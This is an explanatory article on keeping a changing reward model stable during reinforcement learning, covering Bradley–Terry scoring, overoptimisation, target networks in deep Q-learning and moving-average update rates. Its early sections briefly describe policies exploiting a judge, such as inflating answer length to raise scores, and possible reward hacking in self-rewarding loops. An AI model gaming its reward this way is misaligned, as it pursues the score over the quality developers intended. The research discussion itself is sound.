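# Slow-moving judges: stabilising a changing reward model with moving averages and penalties on change

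## Why judges change during training, and what goes wrong when they do

A slow-moving judge is a grading model that changes only gradually while a second model trains on its grades. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kinds of output that earned higher numbers. In a video game, the reward can simply be the score. Much of what people want from language models, such as a fair summary or a tactful letter, has no built-in score, so developers have another model grade it. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades its outputs is called the judge. Developers often update the judge while the policy is still training on it, mostly for good reasons, but this changes what the policy is rewarded for as it learns.

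### How a policy learns from a judge

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate example answers. They sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model on the choices. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. The update makes the answer more likely if it scored above the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely if it scored below.

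A reward model gives each answer a single number, although the people who supplied the data only ever made choices. The bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Say the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. With a gap of 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. A choice of B pushes the two scores towards each other nearly three times as hard as a choice of A pushes them apart.

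Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same 73 per cent, because only the gap between the scores matters. Two judges can therefore give every response a different score and still rank the responses the same way. To account for this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they compared the models. The effect of a gap also depends on how noisy the preferences are assumed to be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the gap by a noise scale, and a noise scale of 2 would reduce the 73 per cent above to 62.

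A prompted language model can do the same job. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that output only a score from generative ones that write out a verdict, and describes work in which an off-the-shelf language model supplies the reward directly. The prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) awards up to five points, with one for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to an answer with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous. The model justifies its total in at most 100 words before stating it. Because the totals vary between samples, Yuan and colleagues averaged three.

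### Why developers do not simply freeze the judge

Freezing the judge would keep the target fixed, but the policy would still change. The judge learned from people's comparisons of the starting policy's answers, and after some thousands of updates the policy no longer writes answers like those. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, a reward model may learn to score length itself, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

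The result is overoptimisation: the policy's score from the judge keeps rising while its true quality falls. Measuring it takes some access to true quality, which is expensive when it has to come from people. Gao and colleagues got round this by letting a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for the human annotators. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained policies against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted it with

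R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from where it started. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, though. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons can leave the policy short of the optimum if they all come from the starting policy. A reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, so fitting it makes it most accurate where the data lie, and the best fit to the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit to the current policy's. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the largest possible gain from M comparisons grows like the square root of log M, and that curve fitted well when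 they varied M from 600 to 300,000. A five-hundredfold increase in labelling over that range raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent. Their theory assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance. They leave to future work the case where a developer picks pairs during training, by collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers.

It is also common to keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given distance from the start, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

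The remaining option is to update the judge, and the formula above suggests how much that might gain. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal legs, with a new reward model for each. Each leg contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the k legs sum to d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single frozen reward model gives. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from leg to leg and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the legs get very short. Ackermann and colleagues call retraining after every policy update computationally infeasible. They instead refit the judge once every so many updates, so it stays fixed between refits and changes abruptly at each one.

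### Three ways a judge changes

Judges change because they share weights with the policy, because developers retrain them, or because someone rewrites their instructions. A remedy for one of these causes may have no effect on another.

**Shared weights.** In self-rewarding training, the policy or a copy of it is also the judge. Yuan and colleagues established this approach in 2024 with Llama 2 70B. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them using the five-point prompt. The next version of the model trained on pairs of the best and worst answers by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. That version then graded its own answers. The judge had no further training in grading after the first round, yet its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7 per cent to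 80.4 and then 81.7.

That is a good result for accuracy, but we can learn little about stability from it. A net gain of three points could mean that 3 per cent of the pairs changed between right and wrong, or that nearly 40 per cent did and most of the changes cancelled out. Average answer length more than doubled. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and left open whether reward hacking was at work. Wu and colleagues later extended the loop by having the model grade its own gradings as well, as *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) recounts. A loop like this can collapse if it has no outside labels at all, as a later section discusses.

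Some judges are separate from the policy but still depend on it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds its judge the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that the policy computes as it processes text. In principle, the judge's score for the same answer can then drift as the policy trains, even if the judge's own weights don't change.

In **retraining**, the judge has its own weights and developers update them on purpose. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) attributes one version to Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in which people label new answers from the best current policy and a new reward model trains on the labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain without new human labels by reusing the old comparisons and giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is relatively more likely to write. Retraining can also happen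 at every training iteration. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where the policy writes critiques, each iteration first updates the judge on one part of the data, then uses it to score the rest.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, go furthest in this direction, training policy and judge together at every step. Their policies operate a desktop computer, play a text-based household game called ALFWorld, or write code. In the first two settings the judge is a language model that looks at a single step of the policy's attempt, reasons about it, and votes +1 or −1, three times over. When the attempt ends, a check independent of the judge returns an outcome O, also +1 or −1. The reward for the step is

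R = O + λ × (average vote)

with λ = 1 by default. The judge trains on the same quantity, each vote earning R multiplied by the vote itself. Take a successful attempt and a step with two votes for and one against. The average vote is 1/3 and R is 4/3, so each favourable vote earns 4/3 and the dissenting one loses as much.

When λ is 1, the votes can never outweigh the outcome, because even three favourable votes on a step in a failed attempt only bring R to zero. When λ is 4, two votes to one in favour of that step make R equal to −1 + 4/3, which is positive, so the judge trains towards its own majority even though the attempt failed. When Wang and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 4, the judge's accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 62.4 to 60.2 per cent, while its agreement with a stronger model about individual steps rose from 55.5 to 57.4 per cent.

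Joint training helped the policy. In ALFWorld, the policy completed 51.1 per cent of tasks with a fixed judge and 55.6 per cent with a judge in training. On the computer tasks, the same change raised completion from 48.3 to 49.6 per cent, or about three more tasks in 230. Updating the judge can therefore help when an outcome check anchors it, but the experiment didn't test whether a slower judge would have helped more.

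**New instructions.** A prompted judge can change without any training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalisation schemes as parts of the reward function and recommends keeping versions of them alongside the model. Changing the prompt alone can have a large effect. Before settling on their additive prompt, Yuan and colleagues tried another five-point prompt that described the grades as multiple-choice categories. With identical weights, the judge agreed with human rankings on 65.1 per cent of pairs under the additive prompt and 26.6 per cent under the other. (Guessing would get half, so tied scores presumably counted as misses.) No round of training in their paper changed the judge's agreement nearly as much. A running average of the judge's weights can't protect against this, because the weights never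 changed, but averaging the scores under the old and new prompts might.

### One prompt, two answers

In an invented example of how a changing judge affects a policy, the prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. Answer A gives only the figure, about 85 °C. Answer B gives the same figure after three paragraphs on atmospheric pressure. The policy writes each answer half the time.

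The newest judge scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.4, and a moderate policy update raises the share of B to 62 per cent. The judge is then updated and scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.0. A similar policy update brings B back to 51 per cent. Each policy update favoured the option that the judge scored higher at the time, but the policy has ended up almost where it began.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge has changed only slightly, from predicting that 60 per cent of people prefer B to predicting that 60 per cent prefer A. Close calls like this flip most easily, and many training methods then ignore how close they were. Wang and colleagues standardise rewards across attempts at the same task. With two answers, the standardised rewards are the same distance above and below average whether the original gap was 0.4 or 4. In Yuan and colleagues' method, a flip swaps the winner and loser.

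The flip may have corrected a bias towards length in the first judge, in which case the policy should follow at once and any delay does some harm. Or it may reflect a few odd labels, and the next update will undo it. The reward looks the same in both cases. When the next batch of comparisons comes from the policy's own answers, changes in the policy also affect the judge, so the target moves partly in response to the policy. Deep Q-learning has a similar loop, and its standard remedy, a lagging copy called a target network, inspired much of what follows.

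Researchers have three main ways to slow a judge's changes. Averaging over time takes the reward from a slow judge, whose weights are a running average of the newest judge's weights across successive updates. Averaging over models merges several reward models into one, in the hope that their errors partly cancel. Penalising change adds a penalty to the judge's training loss that grows as its weights, scores or rankings move away from those of an earlier judge.

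## Target networks in deep Q-learning

Q-learning learns how good each action is in each situation. In the Atari game Breakout, the situation (the state, s) is what the screen shows, and the action (a) is a joystick movement. The method learns a number Q(s, a), the total reward a player can expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now is worth 0.37 of a point scored now. A program that knew Q exactly could play as well as possible by always picking the action with the highest value.

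### Bootstrapping

One way to learn Q is to play each game to the end, add up the discounted rewards and use the total as the training target. Q-learning doesn't wait that long. After a single step, the program has a reward r and a new state s′, and it computes the target

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The update then moves Q(s, a) a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards y. Suppose that Q(s, a) is 5, the step earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 6, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14.

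Only the 1 in that target came from the game. The 6 is an estimate that the same procedure produced earlier, and it may be wrong. Researchers use the term bootstrapping for training an estimate towards a target that contains another of the learner's own estimates. It can work because the discount shrinks errors. If the 6 is off by 1, the target is off by only 0.9. Suppose a program keeps a table with a separate value for every state and action, and replaces every value with its exact target. The largest error in the table then falls to at most γ times its former size, and repeating the process brings all the values as close to the truth as we like.

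Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so deep Q-learning computes Q with a neural network that uses the same weights for every state. An update that raises the value of one screen also changes the values of similar screens, and the next screen in a game usually looks much like the last. The target can therefore rise along with the estimate. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when one network supplies both, each update changes them together, which can lead to divergence, in which the values grow without limit. Parr (2025) recounts in *DQN and Atari Games* that for some 20 years after a successful 1992 backgammon program, attempts to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks often ended in bad policies or in weights that went to infinity.

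### Hard and soft updates

That changed with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained on 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. They listed several causes of instability. Successive screens are highly correlated, a small change in Q can change the policy and so the data it collects, and the values are correlated with their own targets. For the problems with the data they used experience replay, in which the program stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. For the correlation with the targets they used a target network, a second copy of the network with older weights θ⁻. The loss is the average, over the sampled steps, of

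(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

Training adjusts only θ and treats the target as a constant. After every C updates, the program copies θ into θ⁻. *CNNs and Deep Q Learning* (Tan and Brunskill, 2018) reports that C was 10,000 in the original system.

Between copies to the target network, the Q-network is trained on an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a compromise between a target that moves at every step, which may make learning unstable, and one that never moves, which would prevent progress. An older method, neural fitted Q-iteration, was closer to using a fixed target. It trained networks from scratch over hundreds of iterations, which Mnih and colleagues considered too inefficient for large networks.

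Copying at intervals makes the lag uneven. Just after a copy the target network is up to date, and just before the next one it is almost 10,000 updates old. Lillicrap and colleagues (2015) used a soft update instead in their method DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). After each training update, the program sets

θ⁻ ← (1 − τ)θ⁻ + τθ

so the weights of the target network are an exponential moving average of the weights in training. With τ = 0.001, each update mixes in a thousandth of the newest weights. The target then drifts and never jumps, at a lag that a later section works out. Both forms are now standard, though Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, notes that the theory behind them is still incomplete.

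### What the target network added in Atari games

Mnih and colleagues also trained DQN with replay and the target network switched on or off in every combination. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of the main experiment, and they tried three learning rates. They tested each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 6*, gives the results for five games, rounded to whole points:

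| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Adding the target network raised the score in every game, with or without replay. With replay, the gain ranged from 21 per cent in Enduro to a factor of 3.5 in Seaquest. In every game except Seaquest, replay alone raised the score more than the target network alone. In Breakout, replay alone raised it from 3 to 241, while the target network alone raised it only to 10.

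The table is weak evidence about stability, though. It reports peak scores, so a run that reached 241 in Breakout and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed at 241. It also compares the standard copying interval only with having no target network, so it doesn't show whether a slower or faster target would have done better.

### A case where lag only delays divergence

A small example shows what a target network can't do. State A leads to state B, and there are no rewards, so every true value is zero. The network has a single weight w and gives A the value w and B the value 2w. The discount is 0.9, and training uses only the step from A to B.

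The target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is always 1.8 times A's current value. Without a target network, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.8α. At a learning rate of 0.01, w doubles about every 87 updates, although the correct value is zero.

With a target network that has its own weight w⁻, the target stays at 1.8w⁻ until the next copy. If training has time to fit this target fully, w ends up at 1.8w⁻. Each copy then multiplies the weight by 1.8, and ten copies multiply it by 357. With a copy every 10,000 updates, the weight takes about 11,800 updates to double instead of 87.

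Soft updates lead to the same place. If the network again fits its target fully before each soft update, then w⁻ becomes

(1 − τ)w⁻ + τ × 1.8w⁻ = (1 + 0.8τ)w⁻

At τ = 0.005, the weight doubles in about 174 soft updates, and at τ = 0.001 in about 867. An incomplete fit slows the growth further but doesn't stop it, and no choice of C or τ brings the factor below 1.

The trouble arises because the program doesn't train on B. Suppose it trains on B as often as on A, and the game ends after B with no reward, so B's target is zero. A full fit now has to bring w close to 1.8w⁻ and 2w close to zero, and least squares gives w = 0.36w⁻. The weight shrinks by almost two thirds at each copy. Plain Q-learning would also converge here if the learning rate is small.

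A program that trained only on the games it was currently playing would see B as often as A. But replay, or any other data from a different policy, can change the proportions. Q-learning can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy, which is why researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

### When lag does help

With a second weight, plain Q-learning can diverge where Q-learning with a target network converges. Take two states whose values are the weights x and y, again with no rewards. The network computes the values of their successor states from the same two weights, so that the target for x is 1.4x − y and the target for y is x − 0.8y. The program trains on the first state ten times as often as on the second, so the effective learning rate for x is ten times that for y.

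If the targets move at every update, x starts to grow before y is large enough to limit it. x overshoots before y catches up, and the two weights oscillate more and more widely. The same problem converges with a target network and a full fit between copies, because the fixed target gives y, the slower weight, time to catch up. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the first copy gives 1.4 and 1.0, the next 0.96 and 0.60, and the one after that 0.74 and 0.48. From there both weights shrink by about a quarter at each copy.

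Lee proves a general version of this for Q-learning in which values are a linear function of the weights. With a copying interval of m updates, a target network gives ordinary Q-learning when m is 1 and approaches full fitting as m grows. Each step multiplies the error by a matrix that depends on which actions currently look best. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1 for full fitting, and the learning rate is within a stated limit, Q-learning with a target network converges to the exact solution whenever the copying interval is long enough or τ is small enough. In the example with one weight, the joint spectral radius for full fitting is 1.8, so the theorem doesn't apply.

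Full fitting can converge where ordinary Q-learning diverges, and the reverse can also happen. Between these extremes, a longer interval between target updates is not always safer. The theorem guarantees convergence only when the interval is long enough.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, extend the analysis to neural networks, for the simpler task of estimating values under a fixed policy. They call training with a target network partially fitted policy evaluation, because the network gets k updates to fit each target and may not finish. They treat those k updates as a single step of the target network and ask whether that step shrinks the error. It does, apart from noise, if the following quantity is below 1:

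q^(k−1) × T + (1 + q^(k−1)) × F

T is a bound on how much one ordinary update can multiply the error, and F is the same bound for a full fit. Both are computed from Jacobians, the matrices that describe how the update responds to small changes in the weights. The share of the fitting error that survives one update is q. As k grows, q^(k−1) vanishes and the expression falls to F. The error therefore still shrinks when T is above 1, provided F is below 1 and k is large enough.

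Fellows and colleagues illustrate the formula with F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The required k depends on the curvature of the loss (how steeply it rises away from its minimum), because weights learn slowly in directions where the loss is flat. Their theorem guarantees convergence when k is at least 28 if the smallest curvature is 1, and at least 275 if it is 0.1. Even then, noise in the samples keeps the weights fluctuating at some distance from the solution, though a smaller learning rate reduces that distance.

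They also find that the benefit disappears if the learning rate decays to zero. The weights then barely move between copies, so freezing the target makes little difference.

Their experiment used Baird's counterexample, a small linear problem from 1995 known for making bootstrapping diverge. All rewards are zero and the network can represent the correct answer. The training data cover every state equally, while the policy under evaluation goes to one state and stays there. With a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01, training diverged at k = 1, 5 and 10, more slowly at the higher values, and converged when k was 500 or more. This is much better evidence about stability than the Atari scores because it measures the error directly, but it comes from a toy problem.

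A longer interval is not enough for problems where F is above 1. For these, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) add projections, which keep the weights within bounds, and regularisation, an extra term in the loss. In the one-weight example, adding a penalty of ηw² changes the full fit from 1.8w⁻ to 1.8w⁻/(1 + η), so the weight shrinks at each copy when η exceeds 0.8.

Lee points out, as do Fellows and colleagues, that the penalty makes training converge to the solution of a different problem. If the step from A to B gave a reward of 1, the weight would settle at 5 with η = 1 and at 0.83 with η = 2, so the result would depend more on the strength of the penalty than on anything in the data.

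Fellows and colleagues prefer a penalty on the distance between the weights being trained and the target network's weights. The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights are equal, so it doesn't change the solution. They conclude that with suitable regularisation and learning rate, and a large enough k, training is stable for any problem, data or network.

The one-weight example seems to contradict this. With a penalty of κ(w − w⁻)², each copy multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.8/(1 + κ), which is above 1 however large κ is. At κ = 9 the factor is 1.08 instead of 1.8, so the weight grows more slowly but still without limit. They also propose a broader family of penalties, but in this example any of them that brings F below 1 makes the fitting between copies diverge, which violates their theorem's assumption that the fitting converges.

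### What the delay costs

A frozen target also slows learning. In a table of values, the effect of a reward moves back only one step per copy. If a point arrives 50 steps after the action that earned it, the value of that action doesn't reflect the point until about 50 copies later. At DQN's interval of 10,000 updates per copy, that takes about half a million updates. A neural network may spread the effect faster because similar states share weights, but the targets still come from old values.

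In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) work out the best interval between target updates when the Q-values are stored in a table. After each copy, the expected error is at most γ times the previous error plus the remaining fitting error. Early in training, the previous error is large and an inaccurate fit hardly matters, so copies should be frequent. Later, the fitting error dominates, so each fit should run longer before the next copy.

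Any constant interval is therefore suboptimal. In their analysis, the interval should grow in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of copies so far. At γ = 0.99, it should double about every 103 copies.

In theory the gain is modest, a factor that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The difference was easier to see in experiments on a small grid world and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. With short fixed intervals, training sometimes failed completely. With medium ones, the agent learned quickly and then levelled off, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded. Starting from the same intervals and lengthening them made training substantially steadier, and did no harm where the interval was already long.

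These results have a different explanation from the divergence in the earlier examples. A table has no shared weights, so raising one value can't raise its own target in the way that w did. Weissmann and colleagues attribute the failure at an interval of 1 to severe overestimation early in training, when a large constant learning rate lets noise into the values and the maximum in the target selects values that are too high. For Lunar Lander, they used plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, Adam, so the best schedule for an ordinary deep Q-network may be different.

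### Learning without a target network

Several methods drop the target network. Functional regularisation, from Piché and colleagues (2021), is the most similar to using one. As *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) describes it, the newest network computes its own targets, and a penalty keeps its Q-values near those of an older snapshot, which is refreshed periodically. New reward information can therefore affect the targets immediately, and the snapshot only limits how far the Q-values move in response.

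The penalty doesn't stop the weight from diverging in the one-weight example either. If the penalty's strength κ is above 0.8, the weight settles at κ/(κ − 0.8) times the snapshot's weight between refreshes, so it grows by that factor with each refresh (1.11 at κ = 8). If κ is 0.8 or less, the weight grows without limit between refreshes.

DeepMellow changes the formula for the target instead of keeping an old copy of the network. According to *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, DeepMellow learns faster without a target network. CrossQ and PQN also have no target network and rely on normalisation inside the value network to control the scale of its activations.

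A target network is therefore one of several options for deep Q-learning, and the delay it adds is a reason to look for others. But the alternatives replace it with a penalty, a different target or normalisation, so their success doesn't mean that an ordinary Q-network could safely train on its own latest estimates.

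## How much noise a moving average removes and how far it lags

Applied to a judge after each of its training updates, DDPG's soft update is

slow ← (1 − τ) · slow + τ · newest

for every weight. At τ = 1 the slow judge is simply the newest judge, and at τ = 0 it stays frozen. Papers often quote the momentum, 1 − τ, so a momentum of 0.99 means τ = 0.01.

The formula applies to each weight separately, so a single number is enough to analyse it. That number can be one weight, or the score of one answer if scores change roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights.

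### Old errors, noise and lag

Suppose the judge scores long answers one point too high, and an update then removes this flaw from the newest judge. Starting with that update, each one multiplies the flaw in the slow judge by 1 − τ, so a share (1 − τ)^n is left after n updates. At τ = 0.01, half the flaw is left after 69 updates and a tenth after 229. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − τ) updates, or about 0.69/τ when τ is small.

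The same arithmetic gives each past judge's weight in the average. The newest has weight τ, the one before it τ(1 − τ), the one before that τ(1 − τ)², and so on.

Now suppose that the newest judge is right on average, but each update gives it a fresh random error with variance r, independent of earlier errors. The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

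τ²r × (1 + (1 − τ)² + (1 − τ)⁴ + …) = τ²r / (1 − (1 − τ)²) = r × τ/(2 − τ)

At τ = 0.01 the variance falls to 1/199 of r, which makes the typical error about 14 times smaller. The change from one update to the next is typically 141 times smaller in the slow judge than in the newest one, so a policy training on the slow judge has a much steadier target.

The third case is a newest judge that moves steadily in one direction by v per update. Say the slow judge trails it by g. The newest judge moves on by v, the gap grows to g + v, and mixing reduces it to (1 − τ)(g + v). The lag is steady when this equals g, which gives

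g = v(1 − τ)/τ

or 99v at τ = 0.01. This lag lasts as long as the movement does.

| Update rate τ | Half-life (updates) | Updates to remove 90% of a flaw | Noise smaller by a factor of | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (DDPG) | 693 | 2,301 | 45 | 999v |
| 0.01 | 69 | 229 | 14 | 99v |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4v |

For small τ, the noise is proportional to the square root of τ and the lag is proportional to 1/τ. Halving the noise therefore makes the lag about four times as long.

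The noise column is a best case because each newest judge usually starts from the weights of the one before, so an error from one update partly persists at the next. If nine tenths of it carries over each time, the noise shrinks by a factor of only 3.4 at τ = 0.01 and 1.2 at τ = 0.2. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every update shares, such as a bias in the labels. Some of the noise in real training does average out, though. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that averaged models gave more consistent predictions and were more robust to noisy labels, although they did not study judges.

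Preferences are harder to stabilise when two answers have nearly equal average scores. In the Mont Blanc example, the newest judge alternated between preferring the long answer by 0.4 and the short one by 0.4. A slow judge with τ = 0.01 that initially prefers the long answer keeps that preference for 526 updates. After that, its preference flips at every update, with a gap of only 0.002. These flips would barely affect a policy trained on the raw scores, but one trained on standardised rewards or rankings would still be pushed back and forth between the long and short answers.

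### Copying at intervals instead

DQN's hard-copy method would replace the slow judge with the newest one every C updates. The copy's age would range from 0 to C − 1 updates, so if the newest judge moves steadily by v per update, the copy lags behind it by v(C − 1)/2 on average. With C = 199, the average lag is 99v, the same as for a moving average with τ = 0.01.

The hard copy removes a corrected flaw completely at the next copy, at most 199 updates later, when the moving average would still have 13.5 per cent of it. But the hard copy also has the full random error of whichever update it came from, typically 14 times the error of the moving average, and the policy trains on that error until the next copy.

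### The best update rate

A slow judge has to filter out noise and still follow real changes in what the reward ought to be. A simple model lets us calculate this trade-off exactly. At each step, the right score moves by a random amount with variance q, and the newest judge's score is the right score plus independent noise with variance r.

Let P be the variance of the slow judge's error after an update. By the next update the right score has moved, so the variance has grown to P + q. The program now has two estimates with independent errors, the slow judge with variance P + q and the newest judge with variance r. The best mixture weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, so the newest judge should get

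τ = (P + q)/(P + q + r)

The variance of this mixture is (P + q)r/(P + q + r), which is τr. In the steady state that is P again. Putting P = τr into the formula for τ and rearranging gives

τ²/(1 − τ) = q/r

If q/r is 0.01, the best τ is about 0.095, which gives a half-life of 7 updates. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give an equivalent equation that comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) shows that a one-variable Kalman filter in its steady state is identical to an exponential moving average.

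Missing the best rate by a factor of two adds little error, but a much slower average can add a lot. With q/r = 0.01, the slow judge's typical error is 31 per cent of the newest judge's at the best rate and 36 per cent at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.01 it is 71 per cent, because the lag cancels most of the benefit of averaging. At τ = 0.001 the slow judge's error is more than twice the newest judge's, so the policy would do better without any averaging.

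The formula also gives the ratio of noise to real change for which a given update rate τ is best. A rate of 0.01 is best when the noise in each update is typically about 100 times as large as the real change per step. For τ = 0.2, the ratio is about 4.5.

A constant rate is best only in the steady state. Early in training, the slow judge is an average of very few judges, so each new one should count for more. With q/r = 0.01, Donker van Heel and Shephard's equations give the second judge a weight of 0.50, the third 0.34 and the eleventh 0.12. If τ is 0.01 from the beginning, the first judge still makes up 37 per cent of the average after 100 updates.

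These results hold only if the right score wanders without a trend, the noise is independent from one update to the next, both variances stay constant, and q and r don't depend on τ. The last condition fails when the judge's next training data come from the policy, because τ affects what the policy learns to write.

Developers rarely know q or r, but they could try to estimate them by scoring a fixed set of answers with successive versions of the newest judge. In the model, the change in a score over k updates has variance kq + 2r, so the part that grows with k gives q and the constant part gives r. But this method counts every lasting change as a real one. If the judge were slowly learning to overrate length, the estimate of q would rise and the formula would give a larger τ, which would pass the error on to the policy sooner. Developers need outside evidence, such as fresh human labels,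 to tell a correction from a growing bias.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

A moving average of the judge's weights needs one stored model and one score per answer. Averaging the scores of past judges would be more direct, because the policy responds to scores, but it would mean storing those judges and running each of them on every answer. At τ = 0.01 there would be hundreds of them, because the latest 229 make up only 90 per cent of the average.

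Averaging the judges' weights gives nearly the same score as averaging their scores only while the judges are similar. Suppose a judge's score is the product of its two weights. If one version has both weights at 1 and another has both at 1.1, their scores are 1 and 1.21, with an average of 1.105. Averaging the weights first gives 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, which is 0.0025 lower. If the second version has both weights at 1.2 instead, the discrepancy is 0.01. Doubling the distance between the versions quadruples the discrepancy because the first-order differences cancel, and the largest remaining term is proportional to the squared distance.

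Averaging weights can fail completely when the models are far apart. A version with both weights at −1 gives the same score as the version with both at 1, but averaging the two versions makes both weights zero, so the score is zero too. Separately trained reward models are more likely to have this problem than successive versions of one judge. A smaller τ increases the risk for successive versions too, because it spreads the average over a longer and more varied stretch of training.

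*EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) gives some reason to expect the approximation to hold for fine-tuned language models. It cites evidence that such models behave almost linearly in their weights, because they already learned the useful features in pretraining. If a judge's scores were exactly linear in its weights, the two averages would be identical.

The slow judge needs memory for one more copy of the weights, but not for the gradients and optimiser data that training needs. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the copy takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, but two bytes may not be precise enough. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight, and with τ = 0.01 each update closes only 1 per cent of the gap between the slow judge and the newest one. Some of the slow judge's weights could therefore stay 20 per cent away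 from the newest judge's and never move. Storing the average in 32 bits avoids this and takes 28 GB.

### When the batch size changes

The update rate τ applies once per update, so its effect depends on how much data each update uses. With τ = 0.01 and 256 comparisons per update, the half-life of 69 updates is about 17,700 comparisons. If a developer raises the batch to 4,096 without changing τ, the half-life becomes about 283,000 comparisons.

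Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, worked out how to compensate. Suppose one large update replaces κ small ones. If the gradients change little over those κ updates, the small ones would have left a share (1 − τ)^κ of the old average. The new rate should therefore be

τ_new = 1 − (1 − τ)^κ

For a batch 16 times larger, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.149 keeps the half-life at about 17,700 comparisons. By the same formula, a program that mixes in only every tenth version of the judge has to raise τ to 0.096 to keep the same half-life. If the noise is independent, averaging then reduces it by a factor of only about 4.5 instead of 14, because fewer versions enter the average.

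Busbridge and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers and speech recognisers, among other models. When the average was used only as the final speech recogniser, changing the batch size without adjusting τ altered the course of training but hardly affected the final accuracy. The difference faded because training lasted much longer than the average's memory.

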